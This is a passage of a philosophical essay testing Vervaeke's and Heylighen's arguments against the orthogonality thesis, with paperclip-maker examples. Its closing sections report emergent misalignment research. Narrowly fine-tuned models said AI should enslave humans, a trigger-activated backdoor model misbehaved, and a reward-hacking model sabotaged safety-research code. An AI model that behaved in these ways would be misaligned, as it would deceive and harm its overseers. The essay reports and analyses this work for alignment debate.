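However, an agent can want the truth for the sake of something else. Any goal gives an agent some reason to want true beliefs, because false ones lead to plans that fail. Stanovich made this point to Hale when he said that actions serve our goals only if we base them on beliefs that fit the world. Vervaeke similarly says that a rational agent wants to correct its self-deception because it doesn't want its agency undermined, but an agent that wants only paperclips doesn't want its agency undermined either.

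Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A paperclip maker can run only one of two factories. It believes that factory A makes 900 clips a day, so it rejects factory B, which makes 800. In fact A makes only 600. The mistake costs the maker

800 − 600 = 200 clips a day,

or 73,000 clips a year. Suppose that an audit of factory A would use up resources worth 5,000 clips. If A really is that bad, the audit pays for itself in 25 days. The maker doesn't even have to think the mistake likely. Over one year, the audit is worth buying if the chance of such a mistake is more than 5,000 / 73,000, or about 7%. The maker can reach this conclusion without caring about truth at all, except as a way to get more clips.

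Vervaeke could reply that this assumes the maker thinks of the audit. Self-deception is dangerous because it hides the need for correction. The maker may be so sure of factory A that the possibility of a mistake never seems relevant, just as the doctor never thought to ask about travel. The maker would then never calculate the value of an audit, despite knowing how.

This is a good reply, but the maker can deal with the problem by adopting a policy in advance. Suppose it has 1,000 beliefs of similar importance, and past experience suggests that about one in ten is as badly wrong as its belief about factory A. If it audits 50 of them at random, it uses 250,000 clips' worth of resources and can expect to find five mistakes. Correcting those gains 365,000 clips in the first year. The maker doesn't need to suspect any particular belief, only to know that it is sometimes wrong without noticing.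 Companies hire outside auditors for much the same reason, and few do so because they value truth for its own sake.

Random audits can check only the beliefs on the list, though, and the maker's real mistake may be in how it sees the problem. Perhaps it should be designing a third factory rather than choosing between A and B. In Ep. 41, Vervaeke argues that rationality includes formulating problems well, which depends on insight as well as inference. There is no obvious way to audit for a missing insight, but the maker could still catch some of these mistakes, though not all, by comparing its forecasts with the number of clips in the warehouse, paying outsiders to criticize its plans, and spending part of its budget on ideas that look unpromising.

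But even an agent that loves the truth will miss some things. There are endless truths, most of them trivial, and the agent has to decide which ones to look for using the same fallible sense of relevance. The doctor might care deeply about the truth and still not think to ask about travel.

Valuing truth for its own sake probably matters more for people than it would for the paperclip maker. People also want to feel good about themselves and agree with their friends, so someone who values truth only when it is useful will often find a reason to stop looking for it. A love of truth gives some protection against that. A machine without those other wants would need less protection, although one that learned from human writing might pick up some of our bad habits.

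An agent that loved truth would also be curious about more things. It might study the moons of Jupiter for no practical reason, while the paperclip maker would do so only if it expected the research to help it make clips. Such curiosity sometimes proves useful in ways that nobody foresaw, but an agent that knew this could fund some open-ended research as an investment, as governments and companies do. The third premise rules out the paperclip maker only if some errors would seriously damage its plans and could be corrected only by an agent that loves truth for its own sake. Neither Stanovich's research nor Vervaeke's use of it identifies any such errors.

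## Whether caring about truth rules out arbitrary goals

The argument's last premise is that an agent that cares about truth for its own sake cannot have arbitrary goals. Taken literally, this is almost trivial, because truth has to be one of its goals. The important question is what else such an agent would have to care about, especially whether it would have to care about people.

### From truth to compassion

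Vervaeke set out this step on Climbing Mount Sophia, Ken Lowry's YouTube channel, in a conversation with Lowry, the icon carver Jonathan Pageau and the philosopher D. C. Schindler. He imagines machines that can correct themselves and care about things, and he wants people to get them to care as much as possible about the true, the good and the beautiful. However powerful they became, they would find reality too complicated to master, and he hopes this would humble them. They might then become enlightened, as people say the Buddha was. Vervaeke points out that the enlightened people we know of extended their compassion very widely.

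Vervaeke describes three possible outcomes. The machines might become enlightened and help us do the same. They might fail to become enlightened, in which case we would learn that humans have something machines can't have. Or they might become enlightened and leave, as the AIs do in the film *Her*, though he considers this outcome the least likely.

On his interview series, Voices with Vervaeke, Vervaeke said that when machines come up against mystery, it "should have a moral effect upon them". He wants them to realize this for themselves, and compares imposing an alignment code from outside to demonic possession. He therefore advises us to "align them to God" rather than to ourselves, though he doesn't mean the phrase in a theistic sense. He thinks that if we do, we needn't worry about how they treat us.

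The weak point is the move from humility to compassion. An astronomer can feel insignificant compared with the galaxies and still poison the ants in her kitchen. A machine that discovered its own insignificance might conclude that we are even less significant. Vervaeke's historical examples, Socrates, Jesus and the Buddha, don't help much, because people rarely call someone enlightened unless he is compassionate. All three were also humans who grew up among other people, and their compassion may owe more to that than to their encounter with ultimate reality.

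Schindler suggested a tighter connection between truth and goodness. He drew on Plato's idea that the good is in some sense the cause of truth, so that nobody can know without caring about the good. That would rule out arbitrary goals, but it is a large metaphysical claim, and its defenders would have to explain how a poisoner can know a lot of chemistry while using it to kill.

Vervaeke also told Ryan Barton, his guest on Voices with Vervaeke, that even these machines would be prone to self-deception. So a machine could sincerely love the good and still be badly wrong about what is good. If its makers had told it to respect human preferences, our objections would at least count as evidence that something had gone wrong, but a machine that cared only about the good might dismiss them as human mistakes.

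Vervaeke doesn't offer any of this as a proof. He talks about "thresholds", points at which people will have to choose whether to give machines bodies or the ability to correct themselves, and he insists that he is describing choices, not making predictions. When he and Coyne talked to Keating, he also said that there are "no guarantees" with children. These remarks suit a proposal about upbringing, but they don't show that an agent that loves truth couldn't have terrible goals.

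### Are the machines like children?

In *NEW AI Book*, a video announcing *Mentoring the Machines*, Vervaeke and Coyne take the comparison with children further. Coyne says that we should see the machines as vulnerable young persons, and that we need to care for them if we want them to care for us.

Vervaeke thinks the only alternative to mentoring is programming, which he expects to fail once machines can reorganize themselves. A child who gets food, safety and conversation will become intelligent without much further help, but needs good role models to become rational and wise. Mentoring machines would therefore require people to become wiser themselves and to put more wisdom into the text that machines learn from. Following the philosopher Hegel, Vervaeke adds that the machines would need one another, because agents develop standards for correcting themselves by recognizing each other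 as agents.

Pageau told him the analogy is wrong because a child comes out of our nature, whereas a machine is something we make. Pageau doesn't see how people could make anything not derived from their own consciousness. He expects AI either to increase the power of the people who control it or to be a parasite on human minds. Schindler made a similar point with the Christian distinction between begetting and making. Living things pass on a unity they already have, but a maker has to put parts together.

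Vervaeke answered that parents do make their children, both biologically and culturally. He also said that a neural network largely organizes itself, so engineers don't put it together the way a carpenter does a table.

That answers the claim about making reasonably well, but a simpler version of Pageau's objection doesn't depend on that claim. Children are born with a tendency to get attached to their parents, want approval and feel bad when others are upset, and parents rely on all of this to raise them. A family could raise a crocodile with great kindness and still not be safe around it. The crocodile is a self-making creature with something at stake, which is all that Vervaeke's account of caring requires, so a machine could meet his conditions and be just as hard to raise. Mentoring might work on a machine that already had social feelings, but then its builders would have solved much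 of the alignment problem before the mentoring began.

### An agent that loves truth and paperclips

Suppose a machine devotes a tenth of its resources to research, purely because it cares about truth for its own sake, and the rest to making paperclips. It corrects its mistakes. It also knows that people don't want to become paperclips, but it finds this fact interesting without treating it as a reason to change its goal.

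The first three premises don't rule out this machine. They exclude an agent that cares only about paperclips, along with every other agent that doesn't value truth for its own sake. That is a much bigger exception than the ones Bostrom allows. But for nearly every goal they exclude, they permit the same goal with a love of truth added. The addition wouldn't make anyone safer, and it could make things worse, since a curious machine might experiment on us.

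Vervaeke could reply that a rational agent also cares about how it cares, so it would examine its interest in paperclips and see that the interest was pointless. Examination can change a goal that rests on a mistake. A man who collects stamps because he thinks they will make him rich may stop when he learns what they are worth. But if he just likes stamps, he has no false belief to correct. Likewise, a machine that values paperclips for their own sake could examine that goal indefinitely without finding a mistake.

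### Could such an agent be fully intelligent?

Another reply doesn't depend on what truth-loving agents are like. Bostrom's definition of intelligence covers only skill at means-ends reasoning, so he could grant that a rational agent must love truth, or even goodness, and still worry about a machine that isn't rational in that sense but is extremely good at achieving its goals.

The best counter-reply is that such a machine couldn't be fully general. If an agent can't pick out what matters without caring, then one that doesn't care will eventually miss something important, and its plans will fail. Its lack of rationality would then limit its ability, which Bostrom's definition does cover.

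This is the right sort of reply, but it depends entirely on the first two premises, and the second is doubtful if chess programs and language models can pick out what matters with nothing at stake. Even if both premises hold, they require only that a general intelligence has something at stake for itself, as a bacterium does without being kind.

When Pageau doubted that immensely powerful machines would turn out to be sages, Vervaeke said that caring and humility have to grow along with rationality, but he conceded that people could choose to accelerate intelligence alone. He expects the resulting machines to deceive themselves and lose their owners millions of dollars, and he expects these losses to push companies to build machines that care. That may happen, but a company that is losing money wants the cheapest fix, which might be better testing.

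### The comparison with moral realism

Some moral realists, who think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone wants, attack the orthogonality thesis on different grounds. They start from Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. They argue that if he were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad pain is, and would start to care. Likewise, a superintelligence that can work out deep truths of mathematics should be able to work out that suffering is bad and that paperclips aren't worth making, and it would then act accordingly.

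This argument requires that moral facts exist, that intelligence is enough to discover them, and that discovering them motivates whoever does so. Parfit's example gives little support to the last two claims, because the man isn't ignorant of anything. He knows how much the pain will hurt and that Tuesday is just a day. If something is wrong with him, it is his desires, and it isn't obvious that greater intelligence would change them.

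Vervaeke avoids part of this difficulty. The realist has to explain how a machine that begins with no concern for anyone could acquire it by reasoning. Vervaeke thinks a machine couldn't reason well unless it already cared about something, so he doesn't have to explain how a fact alone could motivate it. His view is also easier to test, because he predicts that a machine without caring will perform badly, whereas Parfit's man may plan his week perfectly. But the realist at least argues for a conclusion about suffering, while Vervaeke's premises support only the conclusion that a machine must care about truth.

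### Heylighen's argument from search

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen makes a stronger and more explicit case against the thesis in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). He cites Vervaeke's work on relevance and argues that separating intelligence from values would make intelligence impossible.

Heylighen begins with evolution. An animal that spits out something bitter avoids a poison that might have killed it. The bitter taste is a stand-in for natural selection, and animals have accumulated many such stand-ins, from pain and fear to social norms. These also direct attention, because an animal notices mainly what could help or harm it. Knowledge and values therefore evolved together, and Heylighen thinks no single formula for what is good could replace all these stand-ins.

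Now take an agent that keeps the two apart. It builds a neutral model of the world, lists what it could do, and scores each option by how well it serves its goal. Heylighen calculates how many options there would be if the task were just to write a 500-word answer with a vocabulary of 10,000 words:

10,000^500 = 10^2000 possible answers.

No computer could score them all. Open-ended goals make the problem harder, because a paperclip maker that wanted to remove every obstacle would have to consider hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and software bugs, as well as every human being. Its solutions would also interfere with each other. For example, replacing wood with metal to stop termites would introduce rust. Heylighen concludes that a superintelligence with a single overriding goal is "astronomically" unlikely to gain the power to exterminate us.

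On his account, language models avoid the problem because they learn from human writing what plausibly comes next, and human values affect what is plausible. If the prompt is "Killing innocent people is", the model will continue with something like "morally wrong" and practically never with "OK". If asked for a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, the model will suggest machinery and materials. It won't suggest human flesh, except perhaps because its training data includes discussions of Bostrom.

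Heylighen thinks a system needs values of some kind to pick out what is relevant, but doesn't need a stake of its own. Of his disagreements with Vervaeke, this one matters most to the second premise. He agrees that living things get their values from making and maintaining themselves, and that language models don't do this. But he thinks the models pick out what is relevant anyway, using values borrowed from humans.

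The two men therefore fear nearly opposite things. Vervaeke worries about powerful machines that don't care about anything, and thinks we may need self-making ones. Heylighen finds it reassuring that today's models have no drive to survive or dominate. He fears AI agents that copy themselves and compete for electricity, because selection could give them selfish values.

His argument from search proves less than he thinks. A language model doesn't score 10^2000 answers. It picks one word at a time, so a 500-word answer takes about

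500 × 10,000 = 5,000,000 scores,

which is easy for a computer. The saving comes from having a good learned guess about each next step, and it would be just as large if the guesses were about what leads to more paperclips. Heylighen is right that an agent needs some way of valuing the next step, but, as with chess programs, that value can come from whatever goal the agent has.

The point about obstacles has a similar flaw. Factories make money even though nobody can list everything that might go wrong with them. A paperclip maker would only have to remove enough obstacles to keep making paperclips, and it could deal with others, such as termites, when they appeared.

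Heylighen's argument is stronger when applied to the models people actually build. If these models learn values along with knowledge, then the likelihood reading, that AI systems may well end up with goals unrelated to their intelligence, looks less plausible. But human writing also contains harmful values. On Climbing Mount Sophia, Pageau worried that thousands of years of scapegoating and human sacrifice have left patterns in our language, and that AI could pick them up without anyone noticing. Vervaeke agreed, but said that human writing also includes the Buddha, Plato and Jesus. A model trained on all this writing learns how both nurses and murderers behave, so its training also has to determine which it acts like.

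### When a model's values change

Researchers have found that this can go wrong surprisingly easily. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant writes code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The examples weren't about ethics. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. For instance, the retrained model said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice to a bored user. On a larger set of questions, its rate of misaligned answers was about 6%.

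When the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code but stayed well behaved, so the insecure code alone didn't cause the misalignment. In another version, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. That model then gave misaligned answers to other questions when the trigger was present, but rarely otherwise.

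Later work made the effect stronger. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and about 99% were coherent. When Betley's team published their work in *Nature* in 2026, they reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases.

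The effect can also arise without deliberately harmful examples. MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues studied an Anthropic model that learned to cheat on programming tasks (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). The model began to misbehave elsewhere too, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared.

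The models mostly stayed capable, as far as the tests show. Betley's insecure-code models did worse on a coding test, probably because they had learned to write bad code, and any loss on a broad test of knowledge was less clear. Turner's team measured whether answers were coherent, which is only a rough sign of ability. The model with the trigger is the most informative case, because the same network, with the same knowledge, gave decent or malicious answers depending on whether a short piece of text was present.

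This result counts against Heylighen's claim that learning from human writing makes it practically certain that unethical answers will not occur. A few thousand examples were enough to change the model's preferences while leaving most of its knowledge intact. The result also supports Bostrom on the likelihood reading, since a developer could accidentally produce a capable model with bad values.

But the experiments also support Heylighen and Vervaeke's view that values and knowledge are hard to separate. If a model's values were a separate setting, training it to write bad code should have affected only its code. Instead, the model seems to have learned what kind of assistant would write such code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found patterns inside GPT-4o that correspond to characters of this sort, and they could restore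 good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. The bad values weren't arbitrary, either. The models talked like villains from human stories, though only some of the time, and none developed a consistent arbitrary goal such as making paperclips.
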